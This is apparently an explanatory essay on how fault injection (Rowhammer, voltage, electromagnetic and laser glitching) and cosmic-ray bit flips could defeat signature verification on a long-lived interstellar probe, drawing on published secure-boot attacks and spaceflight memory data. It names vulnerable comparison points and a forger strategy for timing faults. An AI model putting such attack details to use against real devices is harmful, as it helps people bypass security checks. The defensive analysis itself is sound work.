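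Error-correcting memory makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. In *ECC.fail*, Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked Intel servers with such memory and found that two well-chosen flips could make the circuit "correct" the data to a wrong value. On an idle server, getting a flip past the correction took two and a half hours on average. They then corrupted 1,024-bit RSA keys, factored the results in times ranging from under 100 seconds to 55 minutes, and got the server to accept their forged signatures. The server logged the errors it corrected, so an operator who read the logs could have noticed the attack. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) extended Rowhammer to DDR5, the current generation of memory. SC Media reports that an attack on a neighbouring virtual machine's 2,048-bit RSA keys was possible on 73% of the modules.

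Error correction should work better against random radiation than it did against Kamadan and colleagues, provided that scrubbing keeps up with the flips.

### Signature schemes that resist quantum computers

The threat from quantum computers is another reason to avoid RSA. Two standardised alternatives are ML-DSA, which relies on the difficulty of finding short solutions to certain equations, and SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions.

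Much of the research on faults in these schemes concerns the computer that signs. *SLasH-DSA* (2025) uses Rowhammer to forge SLH-DSA signatures. It also describes an earlier tool, Achilles, which recovered private keys from faulty signatures in six schemes, including Dilithium, on which ML-DSA is based. These attacks matter for the makers' signing computer on Earth, but probes only verify signatures. We therefore have to derive the effect of faults on a probe's verifier from the verification equations.

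*Withdrawability in Fiat-Shamir with aborts constructions* (2026) writes out a simple version of Dilithium. The public key consists of a random matrix A and a vector t = A·s₁ + s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are secret and have small entries. A signature is a pair (z, c), in which c is a hash and z = y + c·s₁ for a random y that the signer picks each time. The verifier works out A·z − c·t, keeps only the high-order part of each entry, and calls the result w′. It accepts if two conditions hold:

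- every entry of z is below a fixed limit
- c equals the hash of the message together with w′.

A genuine signature passes because A·z − c·t simplifies to A·y − c·s₂, and c·s₂ is too small to change the high-order part of A·y, which the signer used to compute c.

Each condition needs a comparison, and a fault in either comparison could be serious. Skipping the hash comparison lets through any z that is small enough. If a fault skips the size check, a forger no longer has to find a solution with small entries, which is the hard part of forgery.

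The multiplication c·t is also sensitive to faults, because it is the only place where t enters the check. If a fault makes the product zero, a forger can pick any small z, compute the high-order part of A·z, hash it with a false licence to get c, and send c and z. The verifier will compute the same w′ and accept. Both comparisons still work, but the calculation no longer depends on the makers' key. The same happens if the program fails to copy t into working memory and leaves zeros there.

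A single flipped bit in a stored ML-DSA key should help a forger much less than it does with RSA. RSA depends on n having a special form, which damage destroys. In ML-DSA, A is already random and t looks random to anyone without the secrets, so the damaged key should resemble another random key, for which nobody has the private key. Genuine licences would usually fail, and forged ones would remain hard to make. This is an inference from the scheme's structure, not an experimental result.

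SLH-DSA has a simpler check. The verifier repeatedly hashes values from the signature to get a single number, the root, and compares it with the root in the public key. If a bit of the stored root flips, a forger has to find inputs that hash to the damaged root, which is as hard as before. The final comparison is the obvious place to attack.

The schemes also differ in how much data the probe has to keep intact. *Zirah* (2026), a design for a signing device, lists a 1,952-byte public key for ML-DSA-65, the middle of the three standard versions.

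| Scheme | Public key to preserve | What one flipped bit offers a forger |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2,048 bits | about 259 bytes | a factorable key for 12% or more of the flips; an exponent of 1 for one flip |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | no obvious shortcut |
| SLH-DSA | 32 to 64 bytes | no obvious shortcut |

If every bit is equally likely to flip, an ML-DSA-65 key will be damaged about 7.5 times as often as the RSA key, and 30 to 60 times as often as an SLH-DSA key. Switching from RSA to ML-DSA would therefore cause more wrongful refusals, while removing some risk of false acceptance. SLH-DSA lowers both risks. Its signatures run to thousands of bytes, but this matters little for a probe that receives a licence every few years. These figures leave out the program and its built-in constants, which must also stay intact.

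### Checking the key against a hash

The usual remedy is to store a hash of the public key in read-only memory and compare the key with it at each use. In the program, this adds two lines after line 5:

```
5a  if hash(PUBLIC_KEY) != KEY_HASH:
5b      refuse()
```

The probe then needs to protect only 32 bytes very strongly, even if the key has 1,952. If either the key or the stored hash is damaged, they no longer match, and the probe refuses. The check can't repair the damage, so the probe also needs spare copies of the key.

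Muir warns that checking the key before verifying the signature does not stop an attacker who causes the fault in between. Gutmann similarly recommends that a program converting a key from one form to another confirm after the conversion that the original is still sound. He also recommends checking a key's checksum both before and after use. A probe has to check the copy in working memory that the arithmetic used, because that copy can be damaged while the original in read-only memory is intact.

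Line 5a is a comparison followed by a branch, so it has the same weaknesses as line 6. Attackers have used glitching to make AMD processors skip a key check. The effect of skipping the check depends on where the key comes from. If the key is stored on board, skipping line 5a is not enough, because a forged licence still fails verification against the intact key. The attacker also needs a second fault that damages the key in a way they can exploit.

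The makers could instead send the public key along with each licence and keep only the hash on the probe. The next message would then replace any damaged key. But a forger could send their own public key with a licence they had correctly signed, and only line 5a would reject it. If a fault skipped that one branch, the probe would accept the forged licence.

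## Glitching attacks on secure boot

Secure boot is the closest everyday equivalent of a probe's licence check. It stops a chip from running software that the chip's maker has not signed. When the chip powers up, it first runs a short program in read-only memory. This program loads the next piece of software from rewritable memory, checks its signature with the maker's public key and runs it only if the signature is valid. That software then checks the next piece in the same way. Engineers call the read-only program and its key the root of trust, because a failure there undermines every later check.

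A probe's verifier would do much the same job as secure boot. But a chip runs secure boot every time it powers up, whereas a probe might check only one licence in decades.

Timmers and Spruyt (2016), in *Bypassing Secure Boot using Fault Injection*, explain that attackers use faults because the secure boot program is so small that it leaves little room for software bugs, and some versions probably have none. *SoK*, a survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), lists a smart meter, a Starlink satellite terminal and the Nintendo Switch among the devices that people have hacked by glitching.

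### How a dip in voltage changes a program

A processor works in steps set by its clock. In each step, signals pass through a logic circuit, and storage cells at the far end capture the result. A lower supply voltage slows the circuit. If a signal arrives late, the cell may capture the old value, or a level between 0 and 1 that can settle to either. Liu and colleagues report experimental support for this explanation. They found that voltage glitches cause the same faults as clock glitches, which disturb the timing directly.

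The effect of a voltage glitch depends on what the processor is doing when it happens. If the processor is fetching an instruction, it may carry out a different one, and if it is fetching data, it may continue with a wrong value. Because the power supply feeds the whole chip, an attacker can choose when the glitch happens but has little control over which part of the chip it affects. A voltage dip that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large crashes the chip or even destroys it.

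Programmers often simplify all this to an instruction skip, because they can test for that by deleting each instruction in turn and seeing whether the program still rejects a bad signature. In the ten-line licence check, this test finds the branches at lines 6 and 8, and `ok = 0` at line 1. Without line 1, the variable keeps whatever value was already in memory, which could be the "yes" from the previous licence.

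Real glitches can do more than skip an instruction. Timmers and Spruyt glitched a chip while it added 1 to a counter 10,000 times. One result was 9,999, which a single skip would explain. Others were 8,687 and 10,015, and skipped additions cannot explain a total above 10,000. They prefer to assume that a glitch changes some bits of an instruction, turning it into a different one. In one of their examples, a single changed bit turns "add 8" into "add 0", which looks exactly like a skip. In another, several changed bits turn a read from memory into a write. Even this is an assumption, since "the true fault model is hard to predict or prove". A verifier that withstands every possible skip could therefore still fail under a real glitch.

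### Attacks from 2016 to 2024

Timmers and Spruyt built a demonstration on a development board. They altered a text message in the second piece of software, so that its signature no longer matched, and used a glitch to make the first piece run it anyway. Their slides give no success rate. They had designed the boot process themselves, so there was no manufacturer to respond.

Timmers and Spruyt also list several places where one fault is enough to defeat secure boot, including the comparison of hashes, the call to the signature check and the setting that switches secure boot on. A less obvious one is the endless loop that many chips enter after rejecting software. A glitch can knock the processor out of the loop and into the code that follows, and the attacker does not need good timing because the loop never ends. They recommend resetting the chip or wiping its keys instead. By the same reasoning,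 it may be better for a probe to switch its verifier off after a refusal, because a verifier that looped for years would be exposed to random particle strikes the whole time.

NCC Group's *There's A Hole In Your SoC* (2020) describes an attack on a MediaTek chip in a popular tablet. Ilya Zhuravlev, an intern at the security company, defeated the signature check on the first rewritable piece of software that the chip loads. After a search of several days for suitable settings, 15–20% of attempts succeeded, and the best setting reached 23%. The flaw is in read-only memory, so no update can repair the tablets already sold. MediaTek told NCC Group that it planned defences for a later chip.

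AMD's server processors contain a smaller security processor that starts first. It reads a public key from a separate memory chip and compares it with hashes in its own read-only memory. The key therefore comes from outside, and only a check like line 5a guards it. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, supplied their own key, signed their own software with it and glitched the hash comparison. Jean-Pierre Seifert, who had described the attack on copied RSA keys in 2005, was a co-author.

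Without glitches, the key comparison worked properly, and changing even one unimportant bit of the genuine key made the processor stop. With glitches, 0.13–0.20% of attempts succeeded, depending on which of three processor generations was attacked. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement.

After one successful glitch on an AMD processor, attackers could extract the secret keys that prove a processor is genuine and use them remotely against other machines. A probe's verifier holds only public information, so a successful glitch on one probe should give an attacker nothing to use against the rest.

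The ESP32, a cheap wireless chip made by Espressif, is in millions of devices. In 2019, researchers used a voltage glitch to skip its secure boot check. Espressif responded in 2020 with the ESP32 V3, which uses RSA signatures and reads sensitive settings several times. In *Breaking Espressif's ESP32 V3* (2024), Delvaux, Mune and colleagues got past these defences with a single electromagnetic pulse, which affects a small part of the chip instead of its whole power supply. About 2% of their attempts succeeded.

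The pulse struck before the signature check began. The chip first computes a checksum, a short number meant to reveal accidental damage, over the block of data that contains the signature. Delvaux and colleagues altered the block so that its checksum was also the address of a maintenance program built into the chip. The pulse then made the processor jump to that address. They are not certain which instruction the pulse changed, but one set of results fits a copy instruction turning into a jump to the number being copied. The equivalent on a probe would be a jump from line 4 to line 10, which would skip the comparisons at lines 6 and 8, however reliable they were.

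The chip's error messages included the wrong checksum, which let the attackers work out how to control the checksum. A probe that explained its refusals in detail might similarly help a forger. Espressif published a warning and paid the researchers $2,229. Only new hardware can remove the flaw. Espressif says the attack does not apply to several of its newer chips, but Delvaux and colleagues did not investigate why.

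### The RP2350 challenge

The strongest recent evidence concerns the RP2350, a small processor that Raspberry Pi launched in August 2024. The conference talk *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches* describes it as one of the first generally available chips of its kind with active defences against faults. These defences include circuits that halt the chip when they detect a voltage glitch.

Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes the company's offer of $10,000 to the first person who could read a secret from a locked chip. When nobody succeeded within a month, the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It received four valid entries. Hextree, a security firm the company had hired to evaluate the chip, found a fifth attack. One of the four entries read the memory with an ion beam. A verifier has no secrets to read, so that attack does not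 threaten it, but the other four attacks all have parallels in a licence check.

Marius Muench used a voltage glitch to skip an instruction in the code that restarts the chip. The chip then ran a program at an address he had chosen, without checking a signature. The designers had hardened the code that receives the restart command, but that code passed the command to another function that did not check that its input was safe. A verifier would have the same weakness if its comparison were well protected but the routine that then starts the factory were not.

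Aedan Cullen attacked the chip while it was reading its security settings. Along with the settings, the chip reads a known guard value, which should come out wrong if the power fails. But a power fault could make the memory repeat the last value it had read. If that was the guard value, the chip used it as its settings, and its bits happened to allow debugging. A probe's designers could avoid this by making sure that every constant a fault might substitute for a setting means "refuse".

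Kévin Courdesses used a laser, which did not set off the voltage detectors. A single pulse made the chip hash a different piece of data, which contained properly signed software, so the signature matched and the chip ran the unsigned software. Lines 4 and 5 of the licence check are fairly safe when a bit flips during the arithmetic, but this fault changes the input to the arithmetic. A forger could attach an old signature to a new licence, and if a fault made line 4 hash the old licence instead, the check would pass and line 10 would use the new number of copies. Hashing the licence again before each copy would catch this, unless a second fault disturbed that check.

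Hextree's attack needed two faults, which the firm could produce fairly reliably. Hextree also found that the detectors missed enough voltage glitches for attacks to remain feasible. Raspberry Pi has since lowered its estimates of how well the detectors work and of how hard it is to cause several faults. It paid the full prize for each of the four entries. A joint paper, *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), describes the five attacks.

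Raspberry Pi announced a revised RP2350 in July 2025. eeNews Europe's *Raspberry Pi spins its RP2350, adds 5V support* reports that the new chip fixes the flaws in the boot program and adds new defences. The revision also changes the circuitry around the memory to counter Cullen's attack. These repairs help only buyers of the new chip, so the makers of a probe would have to find such flaws before launch.

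### Why a low success rate is enough

An attacker who fails can usually restart the chip and try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Buhren and Krachenfels's set-up made about 1,100 attempts an hour. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that all 1,100 fail is 0.999^1100, or about 33%. The attacker therefore has a 67% chance of success within an hour, 89% within two hours and 99.98% within eight.

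The same formula, applied to the published success rates, gives the number of attempts an attacker would need for a 95% chance of success. The figure for the RP2350 comes from a personal blog, mkesenheimer's *Glitching the Raspberry Pico with a Raspberry Pico*.

| Chip | Source | Success per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaTek MT8163V | NCC Group | 15–20% | 14–19 |
| RP2350 | mkesenheimer | 2.5% | 119 |
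| ESP32 V3 | Delvaux and colleagues | about 2% | about 150 |
| AMD security processor | Buhren and Krachenfels | 0.13–0.20% | about 1,500–2,300 |

Even the AMD figures correspond to little more than two hours' work. They exclude the search for good settings, which took up to six hours on each processor before the first success. The formula is also approximate, because the successes on AMD's processors were not spread evenly over time. The success rates imply average waits of about 27 to 41 minutes, but Buhren and Krachenfels report averages of 13.5 to 46.5 minutes.

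The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate of each one. If a verifier locked itself after ten failures, an attacker with a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt would succeed about 1% of the time.

### How far the comparison holds for a probe

These attacks require physical access to the chip, repeated resets, a signal for timing the glitch, and an adversary who benefits. Radiation can reach the chip through the hull, but it does not meet the other three conditions, so the success rates above do not estimate how often radiation would defeat a verifier.

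The researchers all had physical access to the device. NCC Group considers the risk lower where attackers lack that access, and a probe in interstellar space is very hard to reach. Anyone who did capture one would have little reason to glitch the verifier, because they could connect their own controller to the factory. Secure boot attackers usually cannot bypass the chip in this way, because the secrets and functions they want are inside it.

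A more realistic threat is other equipment on board that shares the verifier's power supply. Buhren and Krachenfels cite earlier attacks in which a program caused faults in protected code by changing an Intel processor's voltage through its power-management controls, without the attackers having to connect any wires. Giving the verifier a separate supply that no other computer can adjust would prevent this kind of attack.

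The laser is the method described here that most resembles a particle strike. Liu and colleagues trace laser attacks to a 2002 experiment that drew on earlier work on ionising radiation, and they compare the method to creating a cosmic ray on purpose. A particle, like Courdesses's laser, would be unlikely to disturb the supply voltage enough to trigger a glitch detector. Such detectors would therefore probably do little against radiation, although they may help against other computers on board.

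Radiation does not reset the verifier after a failed attempt, as an attacker can. A probe that checks one licence every ten years makes ten checks in a century. Even if each check had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong because of a transient fault, the chance of at least one error would be only about 1%. But the chance of lasting damage to the stored program grows with time, no matter how few checks the probe makes.

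Attackers also need to know when the check happens, and this is hard to hide. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed this on a development board in *When Flash Reveals Its Secrets*. They disconnected the port on which the board reports its progress, but still located the check to within milliseconds by comparing the electrical signals of a normal start with those of a start with altered software. They then glitched the check successfully. A particle, by contrast, arrives at a random time. If a check takes a hundredth of a second and happens once in ten years, a transient fault has about one chance in 30 billion of occurring during it.

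In each secure boot attack, the attacker had prepared software that the chip should have rejected. A transient fault caused by radiation can lead to a false acceptance only if the verifier happens to be checking an invalid message at that moment. If the fault disturbs the comparison while the verifier is checking a genuine licence, the likely result is a wrongful refusal.

A distant forger could send that message. By continuously transmitting false licences, each with the right probe number and a new serial number, the forger could keep the verifier constantly busy. Any transient fault in the verifier would then occur while it was handling an invalid licence. Radiation would cause the faults, as with the forged licences for damaged RSA keys. No published experiment has tested this combination, but it follows from how the check works.

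The makers could limit the verifier to one check a day. A transient fault would then have only about one chance in nine million of arriving during a check. But a forger could delay a genuine licence by using up each day's check.

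## How many radiation errors to expect on a long flight

A transient fault can do harm only if it strikes during a check, but a flipped bit in stored data stays wrong until something repairs it. Over thousands of years, a verifier's memory could collect many such flips. Their number depends on the chip, the surroundings and how often a circuit corrects the memory.

### What particles do to a chip

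A fast charged particle frees electric charge along its path. If a memory cell collects enough of this charge, its bit flips. One particle can also flip several bits, which engineers call a multiple-bit upset. *Lessons Learned from Radiation Induced Effects on Solid State Recorders* (Ladbury, Poivey and colleagues, 2002), a NASA survey of flight data updated in 2013, describes several ways this happens. The charge can spread to neighbouring cells, or the particle can cross a row of cells at a shallow angle. The particle can also hit the circuits that control the memory and corrupt a whole block, and the chip may then need a restart. In one 512-megabit chip, block errors were more than 1% as frequent as ordinary upsets, but they caused most of the wrong data because each corrupted hundreds of addresses on average.

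In some chips, radiation flips bits mostly in one direction. In a Micron chip that flew in the 1990s, 98% of the upsets turned a 1 into a 0. With such a chip, the makers of a probe could store "no" as all zeros and "yes" as a pattern with many 1s, so that damage would rarely turn a no into a yes. They would have to test each type of chip first, because in others bits flip about equally often in both directions.

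A particle can also cause a short circuit inside a powered chip, called a latch-up. Cutting the power clears it; otherwise the chip overheats. Permanent damage occurs after about five minutes, according to Wang, Myint and colleagues in *Shields Up! Software Radiation Protection for Commodity Hardware in Space*. Ladbury and colleagues report 2,439 latch-ups in about ten years in one type of memory chip on the ETS-V satellite.

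Other damage builds up slowly. As a chip's total radiation dose grows, charge trapped in its insulating layers makes it draw more current and eventually leaves some cells stuck at one value. In the older memories that Ladbury and colleagues surveyed, the first cells failed at doses between 8 and more than 100 kilorads, while some newer ones still worked at 800 kilorads. Particles also knock atoms out of place in the silicon crystal, and this displacement damage is always permanent, according to *Fault-tolerant satellite computing with modern semiconductors* (Fuchs, 2019).

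Fuchs also describes magnetic memory (MRAM) and phase-change memory, which do not store bits as electric charge. Their cells are largely immune to radiation, as Ellery hoped the magnetic cores in his copy counter would be. But the circuits that read and write the cells are still vulnerable, and an error there can corrupt data.

### Upset rates near Earth and beyond the heliosphere

Most measurements come from low orbits, where protons trapped by Earth's magnetic field cause many of the upsets. On a typical day, more than 80% of the SeaStar satellite's upsets happened in a region over the South Atlantic where it spent only 5% of its time. An interstellar probe would leave behind both these protons and the particles from solar storms.

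A probe would meet more galactic cosmic rays outside the heliosphere, the bubble that the solar wind forms as it carries the Sun's magnetic field outwards. These rays are atomic nuclei, mostly protons, from outside the solar system, and the heliosphere keeps out many of the less energetic ones. The shielding varies with the Sun's activity. Upset rates on SOHO, a solar observatory stationed far outside the region of trapped protons, fell as the Sun approached its most active phase. Voyager 1 measured a sharp rise in cosmic rays when it left the heliosphere in 2012.

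Cosmic rays also include heavy nuclei, which flip larger clusters of bits than protons do. In one satellite experiment, multiple-bit upsets were about 20% as common as single-bit upsets outside the proton belts, compared with 8% inside. A probe may have fewer upsets than a satellite in low orbit, but a larger share of them could affect several bits.

Published rates for memory chips vary widely. The recorder on NASA's XTE satellite held 512 megabits and had about 250 upsets a day in 1996, which fell to 70 by 2002 as the satellite sank to a lower orbit. Owens and Leveson's *A Comparative Look at MBU Hazard Analysis Techniques* gives about two upsets per megabyte per day for the same type of chip on the Gravity Probe B satellite. Skeggs's thesis *Vivid* (2022) cites 493 upsets in 87 days in 68 megabytes of ordinary memory on the CALIPSO satellite.

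On the ground, Wang and colleagues give a rate for radiation at sea level, and Gentz and Peisert (2019), in *An Examination and Survey of Random Bit Flips and Scientific Computing*, summarise a study of Google's servers that counted correctable errors from all causes. Converted to the same unit, the figures are:

| Memory | Source | Errors per bit per day |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi HM628128 on XTE | Ladbury and colleagues | 5 × 10^-7, falling to 1 × 10^-7 |
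| Hitachi HM628128 on Gravity Probe B | Owens and Leveson | 2 × 10^-7 |
| SDRAM on CALIPSO | Skeggs | 1 × 10^-8 |
| DRAM in Google's servers | Gentz and Peisert | 6 × 10^-10 to 1.6 × 10^-9 |
| Radiation upsets at sea level | Wang and colleagues | 2.3 × 10^-12 |

Even for a known orbit, engineers generally expect a careful prediction to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. Ladbury and colleagues compared 53 predictions with flight data and found that 13 were too low. They also found that upset rates differed by up to a factor of 12 between chips of the same type.

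### An estimate for one probe

A rough estimate multiplies four numbers:

expected harmful flips = bits × rate × time × share of flips that lead to acceptance.

Suppose the verifier's program, key and stored values take up 100,000 bits, the flight lasts 10,000 years (3.65 million days), and each bit has a 10^-10 chance of flipping per day. The expected number of flips is 100,000 × 10^-10 × 3,650,000, or about 37.

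The assumed rate is optimistic because it is a hundredth of the rate on CALIPSO. To achieve it, the makers would need better memory than CALIPSO's, or heavy shielding. At CALIPSO's rate, the verifier would have about 3,700 bit flips. At the higher XTE rate, each bit would flip 1.7 times on average, and little of the program would remain intact.

The share of flips that would make the verifier accept an invalid licence is even less certain. If it is 1%, each probe would have about 0.37 such flips on average. If flips are independent, the chance that a probe has at least one is 1 − e^(−0.37), or about 31%. But the 1% comes from the fault-injection experiments on FTP and SSH login servers, not from tests on a licence verifier.

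Counting the weak points in the ten-line check gives a lower figure. The stored answer `ok` has 32 bits, and a handful of bits in the branches are equally dangerous. Together they make up about 0.04% of the 100,000 bits, which gives 0.015 harmful flips per probe. An RSA key would add about 245 possible flips that make it factorable. Including these raises the total to about 0.1, but they are harmful only if a forger exploits them. This count is probably too low because it omits errors elsewhere in the program that make the processor jump past the check.

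Skeggs injected random bit flips into the memory of simulated flight software and found that, with most of the software's defences switched off, about one flip in 30 to 100 caused a visible failure. These failures were missed deadlines and crashes rather than false acceptances, so they show only that a large share of random flips can have no visible effect.

### Error-correcting memory and scrubbing

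These estimates assume that nothing repairs the memory. Error-correcting memory applies an error-correcting code to each word, a small group of bits that the computer reads together. A common version adds 8 check bits to 64 bits of data and can correct one flipped bit in the resulting 72-bit word or detect two.

A smaller version shows how this works. Number seven positions from 1 to 7, put the data 1011 in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and use positions 1, 2 and 4 for check bits. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its group even:

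- group 1 contains positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- group 2 contains positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- group 4 contains positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The stored word is then 0110011. If a particle flips position 6, the word becomes 0110001, and groups 2 and 4 now each contain an odd number of 1s. The circuit adds the numbers of the failed groups to get 6, the position of the error, and flips that bit back.

An eighth bit makes the number of 1s in the whole word even. After two flips, that total is still even but at least one group fails, so the circuit detects an error it cannot correct. After three flips the total is odd, just as it is after one, so the circuit treats them as a single error. If positions 1, 2 and 4 flip, all three groups fail, and the circuit flips position 7, which was correct. The word now has four wrong bits and passes every test. In a 72-bit word, some triple errors point to a position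 that doesn't exist, so the circuit detects them, but others also make it flip a correct bit.

Correction works only if the circuit gets to a word before more flips accumulate, so the interval between scrubs matters. If λ is the flip rate per bit per day and T is the number of days between scrubs, the expected number of words that collect three flips during a flight of D days is about

W × 59,640 × (λT)^3 × (D/T),

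where W is the number of words and 59,640 is the number of ways to choose three bits out of 72. The 100,000 bits of data need 1,563 words. At the assumed rate of 10^-10, one probe can expect the following:

| Scrubbing | Words with two flips | Words with three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1.5 × 10^-7 | 3 × 10^-16 |
| Once a century | 0.005 | 5 × 10^-7 |
| Never, because the probe flies unpowered | 0.5 | 5 × 10^-3 |

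A probe that flies without power needs no energy source that lasts 10,000 years, and a chip without power cannot latch up. But the last row shows that about one probe in 200 would arrive with a word that the circuit might wrongly repair, and about 40% would arrive with at least one word that the circuit detects as damaged but cannot restore. If the verifier treats such a word as a reason to refuse, as it should, those probes will refuse every licence unless they have a spare copy of the data.

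If the probe powered up once a century to scrub its memory, the number of words with three or more bit flips would fall about ten-thousandfold, and the probe would still spend nearly all of the flight switched off.

With daily scrubbing, the expected number of words with three flips rises with the cube of the flip rate. At CALIPSO's rate, a hundred times the assumed one, that number would be a million times higher, though still only about 3 × 10^-10 per probe. At that rate, an unpowered probe would arrive with three or more flips in roughly half of its words.

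### The same estimate for a billion probes

A failure that is rare in one probe can happen many times in a large population. If a billion probes each made one such flight without error correction, about 310 million of them would have at least one false-accepting state, assuming the borrowed 1% share.

With error-correcting memory but no power, the fleet would contain about 4.5 million words with three or more flips. If 1% of these were harmful, there would still be about 45,000 false-accepting states. Scrubbing once a century would reduce the 4.5 million words to about 450. Daily scrubbing would reduce them to 3 × 10^-7, which is about one chance in three million of finding even one such word in the entire fleet.

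That last figure is too optimistic to believe. It assumes that all flips are independent, that every scrubber works for 10,000 years, and that the design has no flaws. Spacecraft have already had related flips and design flaws, and no machine has run for anywhere near 10,000 years.

### One particle, several bits

Daily scrubbing makes it extremely unlikely that three separate particles will hit the same word between scrubs, but it doesn't protect against a single particle that flips three bits at once. About 41 upsets are expected in the 1,563 words during the flight, including those in the check bits. If only one upset in a million flipped three bits of the same word, a billion probes would have about 41,000 such words between them, however often they scrubbed. The estimate that assumes independent upsets holds only if such strikes are rarer than about one upset in 10^17.

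Flight data give no reason to expect that. Ladbury and colleagues found between 1 and 20 multiple-bit upsets for every 100 single ones, depending on the chip and orbit. Most involved two bits, and some spanned more than one word.

The effect of a particle that crosses neighbouring memory cells depends on the layout of the chip. Owens and Leveson explain that if the bits of a word are next to each other, the particle causes several errors in that word. If they are far apart, it causes one correctable error in each of several words. Gravity Probe B used 72-bit words and constant scrubbing. The predictions for single upsets were fairly accurate, but those for multiple upsets were too low by orders of magnitude because the bits of each word were side by side.

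Gravity Probe B had about 38 of these multiple upsets. In 33 cases, the operators had time to react before the computer ran the part of memory that held the damaged word. Some of the others caused trouble. The spacecraft's computers restarted five times, twice because they had executed a damaged word, and the mission lost up to eleven days of data. A probe light years from home would have no operators to step in before its computer ran a damaged word.

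Spreading the bits of each word across the chip, or across several chips, would remove most of this risk. It would not protect against a strike on the control circuits that corrupts a whole block.

### Faults in the repair system

Error correction can itself be faulty. The recorder on Cassini, which flew to Saturn, had about as many upsets as its engineers had predicted, but a very high number of errors that it couldn't correct. *In-flight observations of multiple-bit upset in DRAMs* (Swift and Guertin, 2000) traced these to multiple-bit upsets combined with a flaw in the design of the error-correction circuit.

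The Van Allen Probes studied Earth's radiation belts. According to *Software controlled memory scrubbing for the Van Allen Probes Solid State Recorder*, radiation caused errors that the memory could correct, but a subtle hardware defect corrupted other data as a side effect. Engineers reproduced the defect on the ground and sent up new software.

Testing before launch can miss such defects. *Anatomy of an in-flight anomaly* describes a recorder with 1,440 memory chips in which a single event could corrupt several bytes. Ladbury and colleagues identify a recorder of that size as the Hubble Space Telescope's. Proton tests on three chips had not shown this problem, but after the anomaly, tests on about 100 chips did, at a rate of the same order of magnitude as in flight.

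A shared defect is worse for a fleet than random damage, because a billion probes with the same flawed scrubber do not have independent chances of success. Isolated failures also matter more than the table suggests. If one scrubber in a million fails at launch, a thousand of the billion probes fly unscrubbed. Together, those thousand probes collect four or five words with three or more flips each, over ten million times the figure for daily scrubbing.

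Owens and Leveson argue from cases like these that engineers should rely less on calculated failure rates and more on controlling what a system does when a failure occurs. Calculations can still help compare designs, for example by showing that scrubbing once a century is far better than not scrubbing. But a result of 3 × 10^-16 mainly indicates that something outside the calculation will fail first.

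### Damage outside the memory

The processor that runs the check is also exposed to radiation. Wang and colleagues point out that storage and main memory often have error correction, but the caches (small, fast memories inside the processor) and arithmetic circuits of ordinary chips do not. NASA's Perseverance rover has a radiation-hardened processor, which records about one upset per Martian day, and an ordinary Snapdragon 801, which crashed at least four times in 800 Martian days because of upsets. The Ingenuity helicopter, which also used ordinary chips, had eight upsets that silently corrupted data.

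Wang and colleagues developed Radshield, a set of programs that protects ordinary processors against latch-ups and upsets. On the newest chips, a latch-up may add as little as 0.07 amperes, which is hard to notice when the normal current varies between 1.7 and 4.5 amperes. Radshield therefore looks for latch-ups only when the processor is idle, and it pauses long jobs for three seconds every three minutes. It restarts the computer if the current stays more than 0.055 amperes above the expected value.

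In 960 hours of tests, Radshield detected every simulated latch-up and raised a false alarm about once every 22 hours. The researchers simulated the latch-ups with an adjustable resistor, which reproduced the extra current but not the physical damage. The method would suit a verifier well because a verifier is idle nearly all the time, and an unnecessary restart would do little harm as long as the factory stayed off.

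Radshield guards against upsets by running each computation three times and comparing the results. It keeps the three runs from sharing data in a cache, where a single bit flip could corrupt all of them. Wang and colleagues injected faults into an image-processing program 20 times for each method. The unprotected program silently gave a wrong result three times, and the protected one never did. Twenty runs are too few to show that failures are rare, since a method that failed 10% of the time would still have a 12% chance of passing all of them. Wang and colleagues also could not inject faults directly into a cache.

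The protection against upsets now runs on a rover on Mars, and the latch-up detector runs on a small satellite, where it can monitor the computer but not yet restart it. Neither has caught a radiation error, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work in flight.

In *Logical Maneuvers*, Khojasteh Dana, Khalaj Monfared and Tajik (2025) deal with permanent damage, which an error-correcting code cannot repair when the damage is in the processor's logic. They put timing sensors throughout a reprogrammable chip and damaged it with a laser. When a sensor detects a disturbance, the processor tests itself. If its multiplier has failed, for example, the software can replace multiplication with additions and shifts. If the damage is more extensive, a second, radiation-hardened controller moves the circuit to an undamaged part of the chip.

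Their sensors reacted to the laser, which suggests that detectors spread across a chip might pick up radiation that a detector on the power supply would miss. But the test used repeated laser pulses, and a single particle may disturb the chip much less.

Khojasteh Dana and colleagues reject locking the chip, the usual response to a detected fault, because a satellite has to keep working. Locking is acceptable for a verifier, which can stop working for a while. Automatic repair would also be risky, because a system that can rewrite the verifier's instructions or rearrange its circuits could remove the comparison by mistake.

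### Ageing and the limits of flight experience

Memory errors also have causes other than radiation, such as defective or worn chips. These presumably account for most of the errors in Google's servers, where the error rate is at least 250 times the sea-level rate for radiation in the table. Gentz and Peisert say that the error rate rises as memory ages, and that new memory can run for months without an error before the rate suddenly goes up. A constant rate of 10^-10 does not account for these changes.

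The two Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, have operated in deep space longer than any others. In April 2010, Voyager 2 began sending garbled science data. NASA's engineers had it transmit the contents of its computer's memory, found that one bit had flipped from 0 to 1, and reset the computer in May.

Voyager 1 had a more serious failure in November 2023, when it was outside the heliosphere. It stopped sending readable data, and engineers found that a single failed chip had made about 3% of the memory in its flight data computer unusable. They could not tell whether a particle had hit the chip or it had worn out after 46 years. No single free space elsewhere in the memory could hold the lost code, so they split it up, stored the pieces in different places and changed the rest of the program to find them. Voyager 1 began sending readable data again in April 2024.

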